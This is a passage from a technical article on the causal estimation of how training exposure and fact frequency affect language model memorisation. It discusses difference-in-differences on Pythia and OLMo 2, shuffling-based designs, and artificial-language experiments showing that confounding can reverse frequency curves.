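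Suppose a model trains on passage $x$ at step $g$, and a researcher tests it at a later checkpoint $c$. There are two potential outcomes: the log-likelihood $Y_c(x; g)$ after training on the passage, and the log-likelihood $Y_c(x; \infty)$ that the same model would have reached without ever training on it. The estimand is the average difference between them:

$$\tau_{g,c} = E[\,Y_c(x; g) - Y_c(x; \infty) \mid G(x) = g\,]$$

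$G(x)$ is the step at which the model trained on $x$, so the average covers only the passages from step $g$. The effect on treated cases can differ from the average treatment effect (ATE) over the whole population, but here the two are the same if the training order is random, because each step then uses a random sample of the text.

A popular way to measure memorisation is to give the model the start of a passage and check whether it continues word for word. This avoids estimating how the model would have done without training on the passage, but Lesci and colleagues point out that it assumes the model would have failed. That assumption is reasonable for a long and unusual passage, but for a short or predictable one, the measure mixes memorisation with ease of prediction, much as a raw frequency curve mixes repetition with simplicity.

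Another approach is to train many models, some with the passage and some without. This is expensive, and it gives an average over possible training runs, whereas Lesci and colleagues wanted to know what one particular model had memorised.

### Subtracting twice

The simplest estimate compares passages from step $g$ with held-out passages, which the model never trains on, at the same checkpoint:

$$\hat{\tau}^{\text{diff}}_{g,c} = \bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_c(\infty)$$

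The bars denote averages. This *difference estimator* is right on average if both groups are random samples of the same text, but often they aren't. For example, developers may remove near-duplicates from the training text but not from the held-out text, or deliberately choose hard text to hold out.

The DiD estimator also uses the last checkpoint before the model trained on the passages:

$$\hat{\tau}^{\text{did}}_{g,c} = \big(\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\big)$$

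Some invented log-likelihoods show what this changes:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained passages | −4,300 | −4,200 | +100 |
| Held-out passages | −4,350 | −4,270 | +80 |
| Difference | 50 | 70 | 20 |

The difference estimator gives 70, but 50 of those points existed before the model had trained on either group, because the trained passages happened to be easier. The held-out passages then improved by 80 with no direct training. The trained passages would presumably have improved by about as much without it, so the gap would have stayed at about 50. That leaves an effect of 20. If each passage has about 2,000 tokens, this is 0.01 per token, which raises the probability of a typical token by about 1%.

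One of the two assumptions DiD requires is *no anticipation*, which means that the treatment has no effect before it happens. This can fail with people, who may stock up on cigarettes before a tax rise. It is hard to see how it could fail with a model, since the weights at a checkpoint can't depend on text that comes later in training. But the researcher needs an accurate record of the training order.

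*Parallel trends* is the hardest assumption to satisfy. The two groups can start at different levels, but without the treatment, both must have changed by the same amount on average. In the example, easier passages might have less room to improve. If the trained passages would have gained only 60 without direct training, the true effect is 40 rather than 20. A researcher can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts between earlier checkpoints, but that doesn't guarantee they would have done so over the interval being studied without the treatment.

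Trends that are parallel on one scale may diverge on another. Suppose the probability of a right answer doubles in two groups, from 1% to 2% in one and from 20% to 40% in the other. The log-probabilities rise by the same amount, but the probabilities rise by 1 and 20 percentage points. A study that switches from log-likelihood to accuracy therefore needs a new argument for parallel trends.

If the data is properly shuffled, both estimators are right on average and the main benefit of DiD is precision. Some passages are far harder to predict than others, and subtracting each group's earlier score removes most of that variation. Lesci and colleagues derive the variances. If a passage's scores before and after have a correlation of $\rho$ in both groups, then

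$$\frac{\text{Var}(\hat{\tau}^{\text{did}})}{\text{Var}(\hat{\tau}^{\text{diff}})} = 2(1-\rho)$$

DiD is more precise than the difference estimator whenever $\rho$ exceeds 0.5. At $\rho = 0.95$, it has a tenth of the variance, so it needs a tenth as many passages for the same precision.

### What the Pythia models retained

Lesci and colleagues used six Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the version of the Pile without near-duplicates. Pythia's regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and each step uses 1,024 passages of about 2,000 tokens. The researchers grouped the passages used between consecutive checkpoints and sampled 100 from each group, for a total of 14,300. They added 2,000 passages from the Pile's validation set, which the models had not trained on. They scored all the passages at 96 points in training, from the untrained model to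 the end of the first pass through the corpus at step 95,000.

The 14,300 training passages cover all 143 groups in the full run, and only 9,500 of them come from the first pass. Each group's estimate uses 100 passages out of about a million, which is enough to detect an average effect but not to learn much about any individual passage.

The 2024 results concern models released in 2023, which are small and weak by current standards. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer. The 70-million-parameter model showed an effect immediately after exposure but no lasting one. The 12-billion-parameter model's pattern could be predicted from the 410-million-parameter model's, but less accurately from those of the two smallest models.

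The immediate effect of a passage also depended on the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each weight update. In Pythia, the learning rate rises briefly and then declines for the rest of training. The immediate effect followed this schedule, so it was larger early in training than late. By the end of the first pass, however, the model had retained the most recent passages best, and for many earlier groups the remaining effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large updates write new text strongly into the weights but also overwrite older text. They advise developers to place text early in training if they don't want the model to memorise it.

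This contradicts the Pythia developers' finding. Biderman and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. They found that memorised sequences were spread evenly over the training order and concluded that order has little influence. Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different measures and statistical methods. Their data offers some support for this, because most of the immediate effect in the 410-million-parameter model disappeared when they used token accuracy instead of log-likelihood.

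Later evidence also suggests that the order of training data matters. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tested Pythia and OLMo models on up to a million short training sequences per model family. The models gave slightly higher probabilities to sequences from later in training. The correlations were only between 0.001 and 0.1, so a test that counts exact reproductions could easily miss them.

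The 2024 study by Lesci and colleagues excluded the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model because its checkpoints didn't seem to match the documented data order. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the model's probabilities follow the order of the version of the Pile that still contains duplicates, with a p-value of 10<sup>−60</sup>. The developers had apparently trained the model on that version and mislabelled it. Anyone who used the documentation to count how often a fact had appeared in this model's training data by a given checkpoint was therefore using the wrong version of the Pile.

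### A randomised comparison in OLMo 2

Parallel trends are much easier to defend in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, the October 2026 experiment with matched pairs of documents, because the researchers tossed a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert and which to hold out. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, replacing a small part of the text with the inserted documents.

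The estimate again subtracts twice, but the comparison is with another model instead of an earlier checkpoint:

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\big(L_{\text{new}}(d_i^{\text{in}}) - L_{\text{orig}}(d_i^{\text{in}})\big) - \big(L_{\text{new}}(d_i^{\text{out}}) - L_{\text{orig}}(d_i^{\text{out}})\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is a document's average log-likelihood per token, under either the new run or the Allen Institute's original run. The document $d_i^{\text{in}}$ is the inserted member of pair $i$, and $d_i^{\text{out}}$ is its held-out partner. A coin toss decided which of the two was inserted, so without the insertion there would be no reason to expect $L$ to rise more for one than for the other.

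A single exposure had an effect of +0.0221 nats per token across 4,832 pairs, which raises the probability of a typical token by about 2%. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. When the researchers replaced the original run with another official run that used a different random order, the estimate was again +0.0221, so the result isn't specific to one comparison model.

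The study then scored the documents at 24 checkpoints. Before a document's insertion, the estimated effect was within 0.0011 of zero. It jumped at the first checkpoint after the insertion and then decayed. The timing of the insertion had two opposite effects:

| Inserted | Peak effect (nats per token) | Share left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% |

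Multiplying the columns gives about 0.018 in both rows. The early documents had a much larger effect at first, because the learning rate was higher, but most of it then faded. A researcher with only the final model would have seen almost equal effects from early and late documents and concluded that the model forgets nothing. The near-perfect cancellation between initial effect and forgetting is specific to this schedule, in which the learning rate falls linearly to zero. The checkpoints also came about 500 updates after the insertions on average, so the true peaks were higher and the true shares lower.

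These results support Lesci and colleagues' account of the learning rate with a randomised design. They also help explain why *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, which relies on the Pile's random split, found almost no difference in memorisation between training and held-out documents in the final 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, even for sources that the Pile included up to three times. The study used at most 1,000 documents per source in each group, scored only their first 256 tokens, and did not subtract an earlier score. If documents differ in log-likelihood with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats per token, the standard error of such a comparison is about 0.022, as large as the whole OLMo 2 effect. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect of a few copies, but it couldn't have detected one as small as OLMo 2's.

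### From one passage to a common fact

Lesci and colleagues estimate the effect of training on a passage once rather than not at all. This differs from the effect of high frequency in the corpus. A developer who wants to know whether 10,000 documents about Ouagadougou are better than ten is asking about a larger change in exposure.

One way to bridge the gap would be to measure how the effect grows with repetition. The OLMo 2 study inserted some scientific papers more than once:

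| Copies | Effect (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 |
| 2 | 0.0396 |
| 4 | 0.0802 |
| 8 | 0.1593 |
| 16 | 0.3281 |
| 32 | 0.7258 |

The effect on log-likelihood is nearly proportional to the number of copies, with no sign of levelling off. There were only about 100 pairs at each level from 2 to 16 copies, and 40 at 32 copies, but the pattern is clear. It is compatible with the usual logarithmic curve for accuracy, because an answer can only go from wrong to right once, while the probability a model assigns to a passage can keep rising for much longer. A proportional effect on log-likelihood therefore can't be converted into a slope for accuracy.

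Training on exact copies also teaches a model their wording, not only their content. The OLMo 2 study inserted papers in LaTeX, the markup language in which many scientists write, and then scored the same papers as text extracted from PDF files. In this exploratory analysis of 271 pairs, the effect on the PDF text was 35% of the effect on the LaTeX text, with a confidence interval from 10% to 53%. The two versions presumably share most of their sentences, so a single exposure may have even less effect on a quiz question that puts a fact in entirely new words.

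DiD has a further problem because held-out text may repeat facts from the training text. Suppose a model trains on a page that calls Paris the capital of France, and the held-out set contains another page that says the same. Training on the first page makes the second more predictable too, so DiD subtracts the gain that both groups share.

Such gains can be large. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the gain shared by inserted and held-out scientific papers was larger than the additional gain from inserting a particular paper. Although about 90% of the inserted text was scientific papers, predictions also improved on text from other sources that neither model had trained on, by 0.0107 nats per token for Wikipedia pages and 0.0066 for posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

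Subtracting the shared gain is correct when testing whether a model has memorised a particular document, but it removes part of the effect of frequency. If thousands of documents state a fact, most of what the model learns about it will carry over to held-out documents that also state it. DiD therefore discards a larger part of the frequency effect for more common facts. A small DiD estimate for passages about Paris wouldn't show that the model had learned little about Paris from repetition.

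This violates the textbook assumption that treating one case doesn't affect the others. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* concedes that the assumption is false for training documents, but considers it a tolerable approximation because one document usually has little influence on a model. That defence works for a single document but not for a fact that appears in thousands of them.

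### Common and rare facts learn at different speeds

A researcher could instead apply DiD to the facts themselves, with common facts as the treated group and rare facts as the untreated one. The outcome would be the accuracy of the model's answers at successive checkpoints. Here is an invented example:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 20% | 60% | 65% |
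| Rare facts | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| Gap | 15 points | 50 points | 30 points |

Between checkpoints 1 and 2, common facts gain 40 points and rare facts gain 5, so the difference-in-differences estimate is +35. Between checkpoints 2 and 3, common facts gain 5 points and rare facts gain 25, so the estimate is −20. The sign probably changes because the model learned the common facts early and had few left to learn while it was still learning the rare ones, not because frequency helped a great deal and then did harm. The estimate therefore depends on which checkpoints the researcher picks.

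Common and rare facts have different learning curves, which violates the parallel-trends assumption. The usual check of trends before treatment is impossible because the model trains on text about common facts from the first few batches. Rare facts are also not an untreated control group, since the model trains on text about them too, only less of it.

Real learning curves also differ. Biderman and colleagues found that the gap in multiplication accuracy between the most frequent 10% of numbers and the least frequent 10% widened during training. In Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to correlate with term frequency only after about 65,000 of the 143,000 steps. DiD would therefore have suggested little effect of frequency in the first part of training and a larger one later. Biderman and colleagues used the models labelled as deduplicated, so their counts for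 the 2.8-billion-parameter model are probably wrong. Liu and colleagues found similar differences between languages in OLMo. Accuracy on questions in Arabic, Japanese and Korean typically stopped rising before step 2,000, while accuracy in Catalan, French and Spanish continued to improve.

The gap between common and rare facts would widen during training if repetition teaches facts, but it would also widen if common facts were simpler and the model needed fewer exposures to learn each of them. Difference-in-differences (DiD) removes only differences that stay constant over time, so it doesn't remove a difference in how easily the model learns a fact, which changes the slope of the learning curve.

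Economists have described this difficulty more precisely for treatments that come in different doses. *Early life exposure to measles and later-life outcomes* (2023), a study of the introduction of a vaccine, explains that the ordinary parallel trends assumption is not enough to compare two doses. If the effect of a dose varies between cases, those that receive a high dose may be the ones that respond most to it. The comparison then needs "strong" parallel trends, which means that the average change all cases would show at a given dose must equal the average change among the cases that received it.

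For facts, the assumption is that if every fact appeared in 400 documents, the average gain in accuracy would be the same as for the facts that actually do. Anyone who thinks frequency is a proxy for simplicity or salience rejects this assumption, because on their view the facts with 400 documents are easier, and a typical rare fact would gain less from the same number. A DiD comparison of common and rare facts therefore has to assume the answer to the question it is meant to settle.

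*Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2021) mentions an alternative comparison group: cases that have not yet received the treatment but will later receive the same dose. This is more promising for rare facts. If two facts each appear in a single document, and the model has trained on one document but not the other, the second fact can serve as a control for the first. Because the two facts are equally rare, they should not differ in anything that goes with rarity. But a common fact appears in practically every interval between checkpoints, so there are no equally common facts that the model hasn't yet seen.

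### Chance variation from shuffling

Comparing equally frequent facts works because developers shuffle their training text. Shuffling randomly determines how many of a fact's documents fall in a particular interval. Differences in timing are therefore unrelated to name length, the simplicity of the fact or the fame of the person, all of which confound comparisons of total frequency.

Kuditipudi and colleagues use the same principle to test whether someone has secretly built a model from another developer's model. If the suspect model is unrelated, its probabilities for the developer's training examples can't correlate, except by chance, with the random order in which the developer trained on them. This holds whatever the examples contain, so the test gives exact p-values without any list of confounders. They applied it to more than 40 models derived from Pythia and OLMo and obtained p-values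 of about 10<sup>−8</sup> or less in all but six cases.

Nobody appears to have used shuffling in this way to estimate the effect of fact frequency. What such a study could achieve is therefore a matter of reasoning rather than evidence. If documents fall into intervals at random and each interval is a small part of the run, the number of documents about a fact in one interval has a standard deviation of roughly the square root of its expected value:

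| Expected documents per interval | Typical chance variation | Relative to the expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 400 | 20 | 5% |

With 95 intervals, as in Pythia's first pass through its corpus, these facts would have 380 and 38,000 documents in total. A researcher could regress the change in a model's score for each fact on its surplus of documents:

$$Y_{i,t} - Y_{i,t-1} = \alpha_{k,t} + \beta\,(N_{i,t} - E[N_{i,t}]) + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

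$Y_{i,t}$ is the log-probability of the right answer about fact $i$ at checkpoint $t$. $N_{i,t}$ is the number of documents about the fact that the model has trained on since the previous checkpoint, and $E[N_{i,t}]$ is the number expected from the total number of such documents in the corpus. $\alpha_{k,t}$ allows each frequency group $k$ to have its own learning curve, so common and rare facts don't need to follow parallel trends, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is the remaining error. $\beta$ estimates the effect of one extra document. Using $N_{i,t}$ alone, without the frequency groups, would bring back the confounding, because easy facts may have high counts in every interval.

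The second row of the table shows the design's weakness. If the model responds to proportional increases in exposure, as the usual logarithmic curves suggest, a 5% surplus has about a tenth of the effect of a 50% surplus. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many facts, and there are far fewer common facts than rare ones. The design would therefore be weakest for the most common facts.

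The relative surplus also shrinks during training. Halfway through the run, the model has trained on about 190 documents about the fact in the first row, so two more add only about 1%. An effect is therefore easiest to detect early in training, when the model may not yet answer many questions correctly. By the end of a full pass, the surplus has disappeared because the model has trained on every document in the corpus. Only the timing still differs between facts, and a late surplus may help merely because the model trained on those documents recently.

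The correlations that Kuditipudi and colleagues found were so small that they needed many sequences to detect the effect of training order, even when they tested models on the exact text from training. The effect on questions that ask about facts in different words would probably be smaller. They reduced the noise by subtracting the log-likelihoods of a reference model trained independently of the model being tested. This removed much of the variation in difficulty between texts and cut the amount of text needed by about a factor of ten.

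A similar comparison might work for facts. The Allen Institute ran the last stage of OLMo 2's pretraining three times on the same text in different random orders. Halfway through that stage, one run may have trained on six documents about a certain star and another on only two. The fact is the same in both runs, so its difficulty, fame, wording and total count in the corpus cancel out. The OLMo 2 exposure study suggests that other differences between such runs are small. On text that neither of two runs had trained on, the average log-likelihood differed by only 0.0001 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0075 across documents. However, all three runs start from the same model, which has already trained on 4 trillion tokens, so comparing them could show what a few more documents add at that point, but not how the model first learned the fact.

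Document counts from the next training interval would provide a placebo test, since text that a model has not yet seen can't have affected its answers. But such tests still rely on whatever variation in exposure the shuffling happened to produce. For a fact with 38,000 relevant documents, researchers have to create a large change in exposure deliberately, as Nadkarni and colleagues do when they replace documents between two checkpoints and train again.

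## Can confounding reverse a frequency curve? Evidence from artificial languages

Deliberately changing a model's exposure takes much less time and compute with an artificial language than with a real corpus. A researcher can write the rules of the language, generate small corpora from them in minutes, and train a small model on each. The rules also give the correct probability of every next symbol, so the researcher can measure a model's error exactly.

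In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) used artificial languages to test how misleading a frequency curve can be. In one experiment, confounding reversed part of the curve, so models seemed to do worse on an item as it became more common, although extra occurrences actually helped them. This differs from the error that critics of the frequency explanation usually describe, which is that confounding makes the curve too steep.

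### A language with an easy half and a hard half

The languages come from *probabilistic finite automata*. Each automaton is a set of states joined by arrows, and each arrow has a symbol and a probability. To generate a string, the automaton starts at the initial state. At each step, it picks an arrow at random according to the probabilities, writes down the arrow's symbol and moves to the state it leads to. Some states also have a probability of ending the string.

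The paper's example automaton has two symbols, a and b. If the first symbol is a, the automaton can only write more a's or stop, which gives strings such as "a" and "aaaa". If the first symbol is b, it can write both symbols but can stop only when the number of b's so far is odd, as in "b" or "babab". Tracking whether a count is odd or even is a problem called PARITY. Theory predicts that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, learn the strings of a's easily and PARITY with difficulty.

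Raising the share of PARITY strings to see whether more examples help also changes the mix of string lengths in the corpus. Suppose the automaton stops 10% of the time whenever it is allowed to, and otherwise writes a and b equally often in PARITY strings. The strings of a's then have 10 symbols on average and the PARITY strings 19, because the automaton can't stop while the number of b's is even. Going from 10% to 90% PARITY strings raises the average length in the corpus from 10.9 to 18.1 symbols. If a model does badly on PARITY when PARITY strings are rare, the reason could be their rarity, the different mix of lengths or the difficulty of PARITY itself.

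### Selecting a count and forcing a count

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues drew a causal graph with four variables. The automaton generates the dataset, the dataset determines the trained model, and the model determines the performance. The automaton also affects performance directly, because they score each model against the automaton's true probabilities and some automata are harder to imitate than others. The automaton therefore confounds the relationship between dataset and performance. It is the only confounder because they built the whole process themselves, so ignorability holds by construction.

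The usual study of such languages draws many automata, generates a corpus from each, and compares models trained on corpora with different numbers of target occurrences. Selecting the corpora that happen to contain $N$ occurrences is *conditioning* on the count. The alternative is *intervening*, which means making every automaton produce a corpus with exactly $N$ occurrences. With $M$ for performance and $a$ for the automaton, the two quantities are

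$$P(M \mid N) = \sum_a P(M \mid N, a)\,P(a \mid N)$$

$$P(M \mid do(N)) = \sum_a P(M \mid N, a)\,P(a)$$

The second line is the backdoor formula, with the automaton as the confounder. Conditioning on the count gives more weight to automata that tend to produce $N$ occurrences, while intervening on it leaves every automaton's prior weight unchanged.

Some invented figures show how this can reverse a curve. Suppose that half of all automata are simple and half are complex:

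| | Error at 50 occurrences | Error at 250 occurrences | Share of natural corpora with 50 | Share of natural corpora with 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple automata | 0.2 | 0.1 | 90% | 20% |
| Complex automata | 1.0 | 0.8 | 10% | 80% |

More occurrences reduce the error for both kinds of automaton. But the average error in the natural corpora rises from 0.28 at 50 occurrences to 0.66 at 250, because most corpora with 50 occurrences come from simple automata and most with 250 come from complex ones. If every automaton has to produce both counts, the average error falls from 0.60 to 0.45. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

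### Generating a corpus with an exact count

To force a count, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues calculate in advance how likely each count is from each state. Generating corpora and discarding those with the wrong number of occurrences quickly becomes impractical, because the chance of getting the desired count falls exponentially as that count moves away from the expected one.

To do this, they replace every probability in the automaton with a list of $R+1$ numbers, $(v_0, v_1, \ldots, v_R)$. Entry $v_n$ holds the probability for $n$ occurrences of the target symbol, except that $v_R$ covers $R$ or more. With $R = 3$, an arrow of probability 0.3 becomes (0, 0.3, 0, 0) if it writes the target symbol and (0.3, 0, 0, 0) if it writes something else.

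Two lists add entry by entry, which combines alternative routes through the automaton. Multiplication combines successive steps, so it has to add up their counts:

$$(v \otimes u)_n = \sum_{j=0}^{n} v_j\,u_{n-j} \quad \text{for } n < R$$

The last entry collects all the remaining products, in which the two counts add up to $R$ or more. Suppose that a string contains the target zero, one, two, or at least three times with probabilities $v$ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05). For a corpus of two such strings, $v \otimes v$ gives:

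- no occurrences: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- one: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30
- two: 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.24
- three or more: the remaining 0.21

They call this system of lists the *binning semiring*. A semiring is a set with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the usual rules but need not allow subtraction. Standard algorithms for automata need only these properties, so they work on the lists as they do on ordinary probabilities. The algorithms can also add up the infinitely many routes through a loop, with a formula like the one for a geometric series. The result is a list for each state that gives the probability of zero, one, two or more target occurrences in the rest of the string.

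The sampler then works in two phases. It first divides the required total among the strings. To get two occurrences in the two-string corpus above, it can split them 0–2, 1–1 or 2–0. These splits have probabilities of 0.075, 0.09 and 0.075. The sampler divides each by their sum, 0.24, and picks a split with the resulting probabilities of 31%, 38% and 31%.

In the second phase, the sampler generates each string with its assigned count. At every state, it multiplies the probability of each arrow by the chance of getting exactly the remaining number of occurrences afterwards. Suppose a string needs one more occurrence. One arrow has probability 0.9 and leads to a state with a 1% chance of exactly one more, while another has probability 0.1 and leads to a state with a 45% chance. The products are 0.009 and 0.045, so the sampler takes the less probable arrow five times out of six.

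In practice, this was about a hundred times faster than generating and discarding. A variant fixes the number of strings that contain the target at least once, instead of the total number of occurrences.

Controlling a pattern's frequency this way leaves the automaton unchanged but alters other parts of the corpus, although the plain-language summary of *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* describes it as changing nothing else about the data. If the sampler has to produce unusually few PARITY transitions from the same automaton, it will generate more strings of a's and shorter PARITY strings, so the model also gets more training on a's and less text overall. The experiments therefore estimate the combined effect of changing the count and whatever changes with it within one automaton, which is still a well-defined estimand.

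### What happened in three experiments

The outcome in all three experiments is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far the model's next-symbol probabilities are from the automaton's. It is zero when they match. The divergence for the whole language splits into a contribution from each state:

$$D = \sum_q v(q)\,D_q$$

Here $v(q)$ is the expected number of visits to state $q$ per string, and $D_q$ is the model's average error when the automaton is in that state. For a target state, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues use $D_q$ alone, which is sensible because an outcome that included the number of visits would depend on frequency by definition. They split the error by symbol in a similar way.

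They trained transformers and LSTMs with about 128,000 parameters each. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory.

The first experiment used the automaton with the a's and PARITY. The researchers drew 200 sets of probabilities for its arrows and generated a 500-string corpus from each for the correlational curves. For the causal curves, they forced counts in 80 of the 200. The two kinds of curve differed even in this simple language. Extra occurrences also helped some networks much more than others. As PARITY became more common, the LSTMs' error in the state with an odd number of b's fell to about a tenth of the transformers' error, which levelled off. A flat curve can therefore show the true effect of frequency, rather than confounding, when the architecture is poorly suited to the task.

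The reversal appeared in the second experiment. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues generated 952 random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols, and forced counts in 97 of them, with ten sets of probabilities each. When the target was a symbol, forcing more occurrences reduced the error. In the natural corpora, however, the error rose with the count, peaked near 250 occurrences and then fell. Someone with only the natural corpora would have concluded that, up to about 250 occurrences, seeing a symbol more often makes a model worse at predicting it.

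Few natural corpora have such low counts. In these automata, 30% of states allow stopping, and each of those stops 30% of the time. Strings average roughly ten symbols, which gives about 5,000 in a corpus of 500 strings, so each of the ten symbols in the alphabet should occur about 500 times. The correlational curve therefore goes in the wrong direction only where the target occurs less than about half as often as usual, and that part of the curve also rests on the least data.

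The third experiment tested whether studying just one automaton avoids the problem of differences between random automata. It used a single random automaton with 40 states, keeping its arrows the same and varying only their probabilities. The correlational curve used 400 sets of probabilities, and the intervention used ten. Each corpus had 2,000 strings, and the intervention fixed how many of them visited the target state.

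The causal and correlational curves still differed at most of the eight states the paper plots. At three of these states, the gap at low counts approached or exceeded a factor of ten. At one state, the causal error fell sharply for both types of network while the correlational error stayed roughly flat or rose. At another, the two curves ran almost parallel. So confounding can hide an effect of frequency at one state of an automaton and barely change the shape of the curve at another.

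The size of these gaps is less certain than their existence. Ten sets of probabilities are a small sample, and a different ten might have given noticeably different causal curves. The published error bars are based on the number of training runs, but five models trained on the same corpus are not five independent pieces of evidence about automata in general.

### Why the rare items were easier

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences between the automata that produce low and high counts. Automata rarely generate corpora with very few target occurrences, and those that do are easier to learn. The low-count end of the correlational curve therefore describes easy languages. As the count rises, the languages get harder, and this outweighs the benefit of seeing the target more often until the natural corpora come from more typical automata. Forcing the count removes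 this pattern because the same automata then contribute to every point on the curve.

They don't identify which feature makes these automata easier, but string length is a plausible candidate. When every corpus has 500 strings, an automaton that generates short strings produces fewer occurrences of nearly everything. Short strings may also be easier because a model has fewer preceding symbols to track when working out which state the automaton is in.

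An earlier study gives this some support. Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, trained 15,000 transformers and 15,000 recurrent networks on strings from 2,100 random automata. For transformers, expected string length was the strongest predictor of error: an increase of one standard deviation was associated with an error 11.7 higher, compared with an average error of 13.5. But they total the error over the whole string, so longer strings tend to have higher error even if each prediction is no harder. The 2026 experiments remove this effect by averaging the error over visits, so length could explain the reversal only if it made individual predictions harder. Grouping the natural corpora by average string length would test whether length is the main confounder. If it is, the rise below 250 occurrences should disappear within the groups.

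Borenstein and colleagues' study also follows the practice that the 2026 paper criticises, although the two papers share several authors. Borenstein and colleagues compare naturally generated languages and adjust for their features by regression, so an omitted feature could still distort the results.

### How far this carries over to natural text

The experiments show that confounding can reverse a frequency curve, but not that this often happens in natural text, which differs from the artificial languages in several ways.

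Each point on the correlational curves comes from models trained on different languages, or on the same language with different probabilities, whereas most studies of pretraining frequency compare different facts within one corpus and one model. The closest equivalent to those studies would be to plot a single trained model's error at each state of a single automaton against the number of visits to that state. The causal graph would then need a variable for the difficulty of each state, which may be more or less strongly confounded with frequency.

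The measurements are also much cleaner than they could be with text. An automaton gives an exact count of every occurrence, which a corpus search cannot do for a fact. The models also train on the automaton's full list of next-symbol probabilities at every position, not just on the symbol that came next. Otherwise, a model trained on a corpus with artificially few a's would learn that a's are less likely than the automaton makes them. Training on the full probabilities also makes each occurrence far more informative than a sentence in a corpus, so the numbers of occurrences in these experiments cannot be used to estimate how many documents a language model needs.

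Another limitation is that Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained only one size of each type of network, on corpora of at most a few thousand strings. They say they do not offer a thorough study of either architecture. Larger models might learn the hard automata nearly as well as the easy ones, which would weaken the confounding. Random automata also have no particular resemblance to language. How often a symbol occurs in them depends on chance, while the frequency of a name depends on what people find worth writing about.

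This last difference affects the direction of the confounding. In the random automata, rare items were easy, so the correlation understated the benefit of frequency. Critics of the frequency explanation expect common items to be the easy ones in natural text, so the reversal doesn't support their view that the effect of frequency is smaller than it looks. If confounding in natural text worked as it does in these automata, the true effect would be larger than the curves suggest.

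Natural text probably contains both kinds. In Kandpal and colleagues' human comparison, for example, questions about rare things were easier to answer from a page. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* left out the relation between landmarks and continents because the answer was Antarctica for 74% of the landmarks. Antarctic landmarks are presumably obscure, and a model that always answers "Antarctica" would get them all right. On such a question set, accuracy could easily fall as the landmarks become better known.

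White and Arase's grammar tests may contain both kinds in a single benchmark. In one type of test, the verb has to agree with its subject despite a distracting noun between them. Replacing common words with very rare ones raised accuracy by 9.1 points when they compared sentence probabilities, and by 5.0 points when they asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable. They suggest that common words bring misleading cues. For instance, "bags" can be a noun or a verb.

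In other tests, rare words lowered accuracy, but some of the sentences had also become unclear. Three English speakers judged a sample of the items. In the types of test where the models had declined, 97.7% of the answers the speakers gave were correct with common words, compared with 87.7% with very rare ones. Keeping only the items that at least two of the three had answered as intended reduced the models' decline from 6.7 points to 4.2. So unclear sentences exaggerated the effect of rarity in some tests, while misleading common words may have reversed it in others. These results concern the words in the test sentences, not changes to the training data, but they show why one overall curve can hide confounding in opposite directions.

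According to its summary, the 2026 paper's warning is likely to apply to real language too. The warning is reasonable, since nothing about natural text rules out a reversal. But three experiments on artificial languages can't show how common reversals are. That would require finding out how many frequency curves change direction when experimenters set the counts.

A first step would be to report what share of curves reverse across all states and symbols in many automata, including automata fitted to real text, instead of plotting a selection. The more important test would compare the slope from naturally occurring counts with the slope from counts that researchers assign at random, using the same kind of natural item for both.

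Some of the materials for such a test already exist. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted book passages, biographies and benchmark questions into the pretraining text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They chose at random whether each item would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer possible counts for the smaller sets of items. They randomised because it is hard to separate the effects of simplicity and repetition in an ordinary corpus. They also removed 7,540 documents that matched the insertions, so that the assigned counts would be accurate.

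They also trained models on the same corpus without the insertions. For each type of trivia question, a researcher could use those models to estimate how accuracy changes with natural co-occurrence counts, and use the models with insertions to estimate the slope for randomly assigned counts. The share of question types for which the two slopes have opposite signs would be a first estimate of how common reversal is. This estimate would need some care, because models also learn the wording of exact copies, and natural mentions are seldom phrased as quiz questions. Inserting each fact in varied sentences would make the two slopes easier to compare.

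## Do retraining experiments agree with the correlations?

The most direct test of a correlation between counts and behaviour is to change the counts in a real corpus and retrain the model. Kandpal and colleagues made an extreme change, deleting nearly all the documents relevant to a set of questions. Other groups have since changed how often models train on particular facts, verbs, pronouns and vocabularies. The results generally point in the same direction as the correlations. Comparing the sizes of the effects is harder, because the experiments seldom cover the same items and range of counts as the correlations.

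### Replacing documents between two checkpoints

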